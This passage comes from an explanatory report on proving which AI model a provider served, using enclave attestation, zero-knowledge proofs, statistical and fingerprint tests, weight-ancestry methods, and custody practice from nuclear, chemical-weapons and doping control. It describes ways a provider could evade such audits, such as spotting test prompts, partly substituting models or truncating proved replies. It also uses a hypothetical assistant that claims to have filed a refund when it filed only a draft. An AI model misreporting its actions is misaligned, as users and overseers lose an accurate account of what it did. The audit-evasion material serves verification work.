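Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with enclave support could reduce it to about fivefold. In tests by Cai and colleagues, cited in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), enclave mode on an NVIDIA H100 GPU reduced throughput by only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.

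### Running a probe inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving it had passed its audit. Their audits are benchmarks, but the second stage runs whatever code the auditor supplies, so it could read the model's activations instead of scoring its answers.

Suppose the provider in the refund dispute had served its assistant from such enclaves since February. The analysis could then work like this:

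1. In March, the enclave signs the model's hash together with each prompt and answer, and users or the provider save the signed statements.
2. In June, the expert sends the probe, the analysis code and the March conversations to a new enclave. The provider sends the weights.
3. The enclave checks that the weights have the hash in the March statements and that the conversations match the signed ones.
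4. It feeds the conversations through the model, applies the probe, and signs the readings together with the hashes of the weights, probe, code and conversations.

This would connect the deployed model to the examined copy without the regulator holding the weights. To also connect the activations to the disputed run, the March statements would need to cover the system prompt and any retrieved documents, because the published design covers only the user's prompt. The audited and served models also have to run at the same precision. The design lets a provider audit a quantized model and serve the full-precision one, which is reasonable for a benchmark but risky for a probe with a fixed threshold.

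Interpretability work is also hard to fit into an audit that releases a single result, because an expert usually looks at some activations, changes the method and looks again. Each new output could reveal something about the weights, so the parties would have to agree in advance on what may leave the enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues start every user session in a new enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage. This protects privacy, but the conversation is lost unless someone saves it outside the enclave.

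Speed matters less for an analysis than for a commercial service. At the prototype's rates, 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours. An enclave could also apply a probe during the original conversation and sign the reading immediately. This would remove the need to regenerate the activations, but someone would have to choose the probe before the dispute.

### What attestation takes on trust

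Anyone who obtained a chip maker's signing keys could forge reports for machines that do not exist. In the prototype, Amazon supplies both the enclave technology and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which report to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also puts the weights at greater risk because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak them.

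Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that exploited patterns in encrypted memory, a 2024 attack that used malicious interrupts, and a 2025 attack that made different memory addresses refer to the same place. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a customer can reject a version with a known flaw, but not one whose flaw is discovered later. An adjudicator relying on an old report would therefore need to check which firmware version it lists and whether anyone could have exploited that version when the report was made. This matters more when the accused provider owns the machines, since it has physical access and plenty of time.

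Song points out that GPU attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A company such as Anthropic, which serves one model on several kinds of hardware, might therefore be able to attest only some of its answers. According to Schnabl and colleagues, the GPU enclaves available in 2025 also could not hold a model spread over several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

Even a perfect attestation report only identifies the code. Cohere notes that any code running inside the enclave can see the customer's text, so the customer still has to trust that code or have somebody inspect it.

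### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For a language model, the statement is roughly "the weights with this commitment turn this input into this answer". Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves it one layer at a time:

- **Committed:** the weights, through a published Merkle root, and the activations that pass from each layer to the next.
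- **Proved:** that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. Neighbouring proofs refer to the same activations, so the layers join up from the prompt to the answer.
- **Hidden:** the weights and activations, and optionally the prompt. The provider still sees the prompt, but an outside auditor need not.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without repeating it. A simple example is a test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose a prover claims that

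$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker picks two random numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying the second matrix by them gives (17, 23), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (63, 143). The claimed answer times (1, 2) is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last figure would be 145 and the claim would fail. The check can miss an error if the random numbers are unlucky, but the chance is tiny if the checker draws them from a large range. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and this check takes three million.

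Proofs of inference apply more elaborate checks of this kind to hidden values. The prover usually gets the random numbers by hashing its own commitments, so it cannot know them before it has fixed its values. Wang calculates that a false proof for a 32-layer model would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−37</sup>.

Song says a proof in *FlashProve-Next* shows that the provider holds a valid computation, but not which GPU carried it out. For a long answer this hardly matters, because the wrong weights would be very unlikely to produce the same text. But two closely related checkpoints could both answer a question with "Yes", and the provider could prove that answer with either.

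The same technique could cover an interpretability finding. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed proving a model's results on a whole dataset, so that outsiders could trust a benchmark score without access to the weights. A provider could in principle prove that the committed weights give a certain linear probe reading for a March conversation, while keeping the weights and activations secret. The probe takes very little computation compared with running the model, since it only multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. Activation patching would take more, since the proof would also have to cover at least one altered run.

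### The integer model

Proof systems of this kind calculate with integers, but commercial models use floating-point numbers. Most provers therefore replace the model with an integer version. To prove its answers, the provider has to serve the integer version too.

An integer version of a model does not always predict the same next token as the 16-bit original. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) found that the most probable next token was the same for the integer and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions. Solberg also reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, differs from its 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

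An interpretability expert would have to analyse the integer version, since that is the one users interacted with. Integer arithmetic produces no rounding differences between machines, so the expert can regenerate the original activations exactly if the records are complete.

### What proofs cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one forward pass (a single run of the text through all the layers) of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The following year, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, brought the time for the much smaller GPT-2 down to 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song gives both times.

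Wang estimates that proving all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take 14 minutes, or about two minutes with 12 GPUs, but the system has not yet proved a complete layer of GPT-2's size. The largest complete layer it proved had a width of 128, compared with 768 in the smallest GPT-2, and proving it took 94 seconds on one processor.

Two systems that appeared in November 2026 handle far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to detect when a routing service or an attacker has substituted a different model. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves answers from a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proves about 111 tokens per second when it processes 24 passages of 1,024 tokens at once.

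In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar figure, measured against the time a fast server needs to read the same text. In *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) quotes the phrase "intermediate progress", which seems a fair description.

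FlashProve has some limits that would matter in a dispute. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most probable next one. An optional mode checks every token of a saved reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a provider that cuts off a reply can still prove the shortened version. In the refund dispute, the provider could prove "I have filed your claim" and leave out the "as a draft" that followed. A user's own transcript would expose the omission.

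Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including where it stops and how the software sampled each token. On a single GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model. That rules out routine use by a company with closed weights. A provider might still accept the risk if a regulator wanted proofs for 300 disputed replies, since that is far fewer than 20,000 and the regulator could keep the proofs confidential. At 4,096 tokens each, those proofs would cost about $19.

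### A proof for ordinary serving software

*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song, is meant to avoid the integer model. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, in the format it serves, and to its hidden prompts and sampling rule. While the normal software runs, a recording tool saves the inputs and outputs of each operation. Later the prover picks a random sample of operations and proves that each result is correct to within a rounding margin.

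The sampling saves work but leaves a large gap. At the default thresholds, the verifier always accepts a reply if faulty operations make up less than half of the computation in each stage (reading the input and generating the answer) and fewer than half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Song chose these thresholds to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, which makes nearly every operation faulty.

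A legal dispute may depend on much smaller changes. If a 200-token reply contained a 30-token assurance about a refund, the provider could replace the entire assurance and the proof would still pass, because only 15% of the tokens would be wrong. A fine-tuned version that differed from the committed weights in only a few layers might also pass.

At the default threshold of 50%, the strongest form of proof requires 315 samples. A stricter threshold of 10% requires 2,073 samples, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

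In Song's tests, honest runs of five models caused no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. The verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 attempts to cheat, including one that used 4-bit weights. But an honest provider can fail the check if its software uses the wrong settings. With a default PyTorch setting, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix multiplication fell outside the margin.

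The full proof has run only on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Proving one reply took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating it. That run used 153 samples, with random numbers supplied from outside after the provider had committed to the reply. A test on a 4-billion-parameter model used only six samples. Song's test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered some components of the system and did not connect the proof to the answer the user received.

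### Attestation, proof and replay compared

The table compares the methods for a provider that keeps its weights secret. It treats *FlashProve-Next* separately because its guarantee is weaker.

| | Attestation | Full proof (FlashProve) | Sampled proof (FlashProve-Next) | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the code | Nobody who ran the model, but the cryptography and the checking software must be sound | The same, and small deviations must not matter | The examiner, and whoever kept the log |
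| What must be in place before the incident | Enclaves with the root of the weights in their reports, and saved reports | A commitment to the weights, an integer model in service, and saved inputs and outputs | A commitment to the weights and settings, and recordings of each computation | Logs of the exact input and output, preferably with the seed, and preserved weights |
| What the provider discloses | Hashes of the weights, and code for inspection | The model's architecture and the conversation, but not the weights | The visible conversation, but not the weights, hidden prompts or architecture | The weights and the full conversation, to the examiner |
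| Cost | About 3% to 15% of throughput on an H100, but about 48 times the GPU price in the processor-only prototype | About 70 to 95 times the cost of reading the text | About 103 times the cost of the answer, for a very small model | About one pass over the text |
| Does it cover native low-precision serving? | Yes, on supported chips | No, only the integer version | Yes, within the thresholds | Yes, with a margin for rounding or a complete log |

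For most commercial services today, attestation with a bound root is probably the most practical way to record which weights produced an answer. Replay is a useful check on attestation because replay does not depend on the chip maker. Full proofs make more sense for a few important answers than for all of a provider's traffic.

### None of these can be added after the event

A chip cannot retroactively sign a report about weights it loaded months earlier. If the provider was not using enclaves at the time, or nobody saved the reports, attestation cannot show what the servers ran.

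The heavy calculation for a zero-knowledge proof can wait until someone disputes an answer, but the commitment must predate the March conversations, just as a hash would. If the March servers used ordinary floating-point software, the integer version used for the proof will often give a different answer, and the provider then cannot prove the original one. *FlashProve-Next* avoids the integer version but requires recordings from the original run. Replay can start later than attestation or a proof, but only if somebody kept the March tokens and the weights.

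An enclave can still be useful for the analysis in June. The provider could load the preserved weights into it, and the expert could run the probe without taking a copy. The signed result would show that the expert examined the preserved weights, but not that those weights match the March model.

Customers can arrange better evidence for future disputes. Tinfoil and Cohere already sell attested hosting, so a public body that buys an AI service could require it in the contract. The contract should require attestation reports that cover the weights as well as the software, and say who saves the reports and for how long.

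## Testing identity and descent without a trusted record

In many disputes nobody will have kept a usable log, a seed or an attestation report. An investigator can still compare the service's answers with those of a known model, which can show that the service has changed or that it differs from the known model. If the provider hands over weights, the investigator can also compare them with the weights of other models, which can show that two models share an origin.

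### The two-sample question

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat comparing answers as a two-sample problem in statistics. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted reference, with the same sampling settings, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

Exact matches between answers are too rare to be of much use. Llama 3 can choose from 128,256 tokens at each step, so even two samples from the same model may contain no duplicates. The test therefore measures partial resemblance with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

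$$\text{MMD} = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

Here *k* counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The first term is the average count for pairs of reference answers, the second for pairs of service answers, and the third for pairs with one of each.

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "I have filed it" and "I have sent it", and the service answers "We will file it" and "We will send it". Two answers from the same source match in three word positions, while answers from different sources match only in the last word. The MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. If the two sources behaved alike, it would be close to zero.

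To check whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the MMD each time. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, so the result above would come up by chance a third of the time. The auditor therefore needs many more than four answers.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and 50-token answers, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical quantized or watermarked version about three times in four. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

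The fine-tuning result is more relevant to the April update in the refund dispute. Gao and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that did not fit Meta's published weights at either 32 or 16 bits. Some were as far from those weights as an entirely different model would be. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies in the audit, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that Together AI learned of the results only when they were published.

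### How a provider can defeat tests on text

Cai and colleagues examined several simpler checks and found most of them weak. They trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit versions of four models from the originals, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time.

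Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can make it give a false one. The models tested usually gave their family and developer correctly, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Benchmarks also miss quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

The MMD test lost its power when the provider substituted only some of the answers. When 20% of answers came from an 8-bit version of the model, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. This last result is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the test works well against 8-bit weights. An expert who plans to use the test in a dispute should first measure its power on the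 model in question.

A provider that expects an audit can also recognise likely test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or withhold technical details that would help the auditor. Cai and colleagues consider token probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, but an auditor needs the reference weights to interpret them. In March 2025, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

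### Random numbers as fingerprints

Two 2026 papers use the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100 and to answer similar one-word questions about colours, animals and cities. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

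Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, which took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. A model's fingerprint is the distribution of its answers to each of the 40 combinations of question and language. To verify a service, the auditor measures how far the service's distributions are from those of a trusted reference and sets a limit on the distance.

With all 40 combinations, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. At that threshold, an auditor who checked 100 honest services would wrongly accuse about seven of them. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the equal error rate was 10.6%. These rates do not include drift over months, because the true claims compared two halves of a sample from the same period. Bruckner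 also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, which limits the method's use on some recent models.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed a test called IRIS for providers that send only a share of requests to another model. It works as follows:

1. The auditor asks the reference and a set of possible substitutes for random digits or short random strings.
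2. A classifier learns from 179 features of these answers, such as how often each symbol occurs, and scores how unusual an answer would be for the reference.
3. The auditor uses the scores to calculate how many queries the audit needs, and fixes that number before contacting the suspect service.
4. The auditor sends exactly that many queries and counts the unusual answers.

Fixing the number in advance would help in court, because the auditor cannot keep testing until a suspicious result appears.

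The number of queries depends mainly on the share of requests that go to the substitute. If the reference almost never gives an unusual answer, the auditor needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

queries, where ε is the share, *q* is the chance that the substitute gives an unusual answer, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are unusual and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a miss. Detecting a 30% share then takes 20 queries. Detecting a share of 0.8%, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic's 2025 routing bug affected at first, would take 749. If the two models are harder to tell apart, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

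Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from 17 models, which gave 272 pairs of advertised model and substitute. For 218 of these pairs, IRIS detected the substitution with an average power of 85% from 80 queries when 30% of the answers came from the substitute. Its false-alarm rate was 1.7%. If it already had samples from the substitute, it could also estimate the substitute's share of the answers to within about four percentage points.

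The models in the other 54 combinations were too similar for a reliable test. Many were close relatives, such as two models from the Qwen3 family. The March and April versions of the refund assistant could well be just as hard to separate. IRIS could also miss routing that depends on the subject of a conversation, because a request for random digits would not trigger it. Some OpenAI systems used this kind of routing to send sensitive or suspicious messages to a different model.

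### Differences between vendors of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, and many vendors serve it. Users complained that the model's tool calls, its structured requests to other software, were less reliable at some vendors than at others. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and checks whether it calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. The resulting score would be 100% for perfect agreement, but sampling is random, so even Moonshot's service does not fully agree with itself. These are the results from November 15, 2025:

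| | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service compared with itself, average | 84% | 76% |
| Lowest score Moonshot considers acceptable | 80% | 73% |
| Vendors below that score | Groq (69.52%), Nebius (50.60%) | NovitaAI (72.22%), Chutes (68.10%) |

Moonshot also checks whether each tool call has the required format. With K2 0905, all calls from its own service were correct, compared with 76% from the serving program vLLM and 73% from another, SGLang. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran the published weights on vLLM and at first got results the post calls "broken", because of a fault in the software around the model.

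Moonshot advises vendors to use recent software versions, rename the identifiers of earlier tool calls, and force the output into the required format. Forcing the format can hide other differences. When Groq served K2 0905, the model's tool calls all had the correct format, but it called tools on noticeably different requests than it did on Moonshot's service. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer test suite that includes long answers because short benchmarks can miss quantization and cache faults.

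Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, but it has published its code and half of its test set, so the vendors can check its results. IRIS showed similar differences between providers of another open model, distinguishing 14 of 15 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. A test this sensitive will often flag a provider that is running the right weights.

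### Closed models have no public reference

Anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights of Llama or Kimi K2 and use them as a reference. For a closed model, an outsider can compare the service only with its own past answers or with reference outputs that someone sampled earlier. The developer's official service is a reasonable reference for judging a reseller, but not when the developer is the one accused.

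Suppose the regulator in the refund dispute takes its first samples in May. It can compare them with later samples to find out whether the service changed after May, but it can't use them to establish what ran in March, because the provider updated the model in April. If the weights that the provider hands over in June match the May samples, the provider may have handed over the updated model instead of the March one. The expert would have to rule out that the April update changed too little for the test to detect.

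Users' own transcripts from March are better evidence of what ran then, because the provider had no reason to treat those conversations as test questions. But the MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, and a transcript usually contains one. Karvonen and colleagues describe a rank-based uniformity test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates about 100 answers to the same prompt from the reference weights and works out where the recorded answer ranks among them. If the reference weights produced the recorded answers, their ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. The expert could try this with the June weights if the March system prompt and sampling settings survive.

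A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by sampling important services before any dispute arises. At Bruckner's prices, weekly fingerprints of 165 models would cost about $1,800 a year. Nobody seems to be required to do this. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none addresses, from the customer's side, whether a provider serves the model it promised.

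### Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights

Once the provider hands over the weights, an expert can look for signs that the model descends from another. A developer can derive one model from another by fine-tuning it, pruning it (removing parts of the network) or upcycling it (building a larger model from copies of it and continuing to train the result).

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe a test called MDIR. It starts with the model's embedding table, which stores a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each token. If someone rotated all these lists in the same way and adjusted the rest of the network to match, the model would give the same answers. Training therefore tends not to rotate them, and a fine-tuned model roughly keeps the orientation that its ancestor got from its random starting values.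 Two models with different starting values have unrelated orientations.

MDIR finds the rotation that best maps one model's table onto the other's, using only tokens that both models have. It then looks for the reordering of the table's columns that is closest to that rotation. For an ordinary fine-tuned copy, the closest match is to leave the columns where they are. Finally, it estimates the probability of so close a match between unrelated models:

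$$p = d!\; e^{-t^2/2}$$

where *d* is the number of columns and *t* measures the match, with *t* = *d* for a perfect one. The factor *d*! allows for the number of possible reorderings. With 4,096 columns, a match only a tenth as strong as a perfect one gives *t* ≈ 410 and a probability of about 10<sup>−23,400</sup>. Extensive further training can therefore weaken the match considerably without hiding the relationship.

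Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. The last column shows the share of related pairs that each method recognised when at most 1% of the unrelated pairs were mislabelled as related.

| Method | Accuracy | Related pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
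| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

In the benchmark, the three methods that compare weights (HuRef, PDF and MDIR) did better than the two that have to run the models. But Zhang and Goldstein say that some disguises might escape MDIR, and none of the models in the benchmark had the more complicated disguises they describe.

Other researchers have tried to cover harder cases. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of internal activity when two models process the same inputs, so it can recognise a copy even if someone has added layers to it. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) condenses the weights into a fingerprint that stays similar after instruction tuning, quantization or pruning.

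Answers are a less reliable guide to ancestry than weights. Bruckner used fingerprints to assign 59.5% of models to the correct family, compared with 18.4% by chance. A model that NVIDIA derived from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, probably because of heavy further training. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

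### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging, based on a comparison of weights, that Huawei had upcycled the model from Qwen2.5 14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), introduced the method listed as PDF in the table above.

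Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers vary within each attention matrix in each layer. This gives four curves per model, one for each type of attention matrix. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave the expected result in several cases of known descent, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

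Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the claim on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's released code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. Huawei acknowledged that its team had drawn on other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

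The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Some pairs of models within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so Pangu's score is less exceptional than the usual range suggests. Each curve also has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so high correlations are more likely to arise by chance. The copyright notice is even weaker evidence, because developers can reuse code without reusing weights. PDF's later benchmark score strengthens the case for the method. Since both companies published their weights, independent experts can apply other tests, such as MDIR. Huawei could help resolve the dispute by releasing its training logs and earliest checkpoints.

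### Why proof of descent is not proof of identity

Proof that two models are related does not prove that they are the same model. The March and April versions of the refund assistant probably descend from the same base, so a good descent test would show that both are related to that base and to each other. It would show the same for dozens of other checkpoints and for their 8-bit conversions. The fingerprint from He and colleagues is designed to stay stable under the kinds of change that an identity test has to detect.

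A descent test also does not show which model came first. Either of two related models may be the parent of the other, or both may come from a third. Zhang and Goldstein even count two models as related if developers trained them separately from the same random starting values.

The regulator can still use descent to rule out a file. If the provider announced in February that its assistant was a fine-tuned version of a particular open model, and the June weights show no relationship to that model, the provider has probably handed over the wrong file. If they do show a relationship, the June file could still be the March version, the April version or a checkpoint that no customer used.

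## Sample custody in nuclear, chemical-weapons and doping control, applied to weights

The regulator in the refund dispute has to argue about the June file because nobody neutral copied the weights from a working server in March. Inspectors in three older fields routinely collect evidence from parties that may want to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what countries declare about their nuclear material, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigates chemical weapons, and anti-doping organisations test athletes. Accused parties and outside critics have attacked the custody of samples in all three fields, and many of the precautions these fields use also make sense for model weights.

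### Nuclear swipes and seals

Facilities that handle uranium or plutonium shed microscopic particles, which are hard to clean up completely. An IAEA inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 cm wide and seals the cloth in plastic bags. The sampling programme began in January 1996 and collected some 2,000 swipes from over 100 facilities in its first five years, according to *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski.

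The swipes go to the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. Staff there screen each swipe and give it a code, and 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries do some of the analysis, according to the agency. The code hides the country and site the swipe came from, making it harder for a technician to favour an ally or harm a rival. The IAEA also sends the laboratories blind quality-control samples to measure how well they perform. IAEA analysts then compare the results with the country's declaration and write an evaluation.

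These methods can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material, so dust on an inspector's sleeve could lead to a false accusation. Inspectors therefore take check samples before they start work.

For drums and other large items, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Its traditional seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Staff photograph the random scratches inside each cap before use and compare them with those in the returned cap, which makes the seal hard to counterfeit. A seal shows whether somebody has opened the container since the last visit, but it does not prevent them from opening it. Establishing what the container held at that visit requires a separate measurement.

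The best-known criticism of IAEA custody concerned swipe samples taken in 2015 at Parchin, an Iranian military site where the agency suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Iranian staff took the samples themselves, with no inspectors present by Iran's account, and critics called this self-inspection. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, replied that the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. That December, the agency reported two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also said that Iran's building work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification.

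One of the provider's own engineers will probably have to type the commands that copy a model, since outsiders don't know the provider's systems. That seems acceptable if the regulator's people choose the servers and watch the whole process in person. But watching would not help if the provider had already replaced the weights, just as monitoring at Parchin could not undo the effects of three years of construction.

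### Chemical samples and the Salisbury dispute

An OPCW team decides how many samples it needs before it sets out, and starts a collection form for them. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes how the team divides a suspected pure agent into portions at the collection site. Samples that need analysis elsewhere go to at least two independent laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state normally takes the samples itself, at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The state may also keep a portion of each sample or take a duplicate, so it can contest the result.

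Slides by Atas describe the next stage, in which staff at the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands recode the samples and send them to two designated laboratories. Each also receives a control sample containing a known chemical and a blank that should contain nothing of interest. If a laboratory misses the chemical in the control, its negative results are doubtful. If it finds something in the blank, it may have contaminated the real sample too.

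A laboratory earns its designation by meeting an accredited quality standard, usually ISO 17025, and by passing regular proficiency tests. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, these tests cover chain of custody and reporting as well as chemistry.

Russia attacked this system in 2018, after the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. An OPCW team collected its own samples and asked for splits of those British authorities had taken, so that it could check the British analysis (OPCW, 2018). British officials had told the team which chemical they had identified, so the team itself did not work blind. Four designated laboratories analysed the samples.

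Two days after the OPCW issued its report, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had obtained confidential findings from the laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland. He said the Salisbury samples contained a different agent, BZ, and its precursor, and that BZ was in the arsenals of NATO countries (PBS, *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*). The OPCW's Director-General replied in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the precursor was in the control sample prepared by the OPCW's own laboratory and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. He said two of the laboratories had reported finding it in the control sample, as they should.

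The United Kingdom pointed to the full chain of custody that OPCW staff had kept over the samples. In a statement that the United Nations (2018) circulated, Russia complained of a lack of transparency and noted that the public summary was a page and a half long.

The OPCW's explanation is convincing, because control samples are a normal part of its procedure. However, other governments had to take it partly on trust, since the OPCW withholds the full reports to protect the laboratories' identities. Before shipping the samples, the OPCW could have deposited a commitment, in the form of a hash of the control's recipe mixed with a random value. If it had then revealed the recipe and the random value when Lavrov made his claim, anyone could have confirmed that the precursor was in the recipe from the start.

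### Two bottles of urine

Doping control has the most detailed rules of the three. The current revision, the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Testing*, applies from January 2027. Collectors normally give no advance notice, and the athlete is usually the first person to learn of the test. From that moment, someone observes the athlete until the session ends.

The urine goes into two transparent bottles, A and B, with unique numbers and seals that show tampering. An independent institution must have tested this type of bottle. The athlete and the collector can both check the seals, and the athlete can write down any objection before signing the form. The laboratory receives the bottle numbers but no document that identifies the athlete. A custody record must state where the samples are and who has access to them. If something goes wrong in transport, the organisation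 responsible for collecting the samples checks that record, and the authority that ordered the test considers whether to void the samples.

The laboratory first analyses the A sample. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can request analysis of B, normally in the same laboratory. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) sets out how this works:

1. The athlete may attend with up to two representatives. If neither the athlete nor a representative comes, the laboratory appoints an independent witness.
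2. They check that the seal is intact and that the number on the bottle matches the collection form, and they sign a statement to that effect.
3. If someone refuses to sign because of a broken seal or a wrong number, the laboratory stops and asks for instructions. If someone refuses for any other reason, the laboratory records the reason and carries on.
4. The laboratory opens the bottle, takes what it needs and reseals the rest in front of them. They should be able to choose the new seal from several identical ones, if available.
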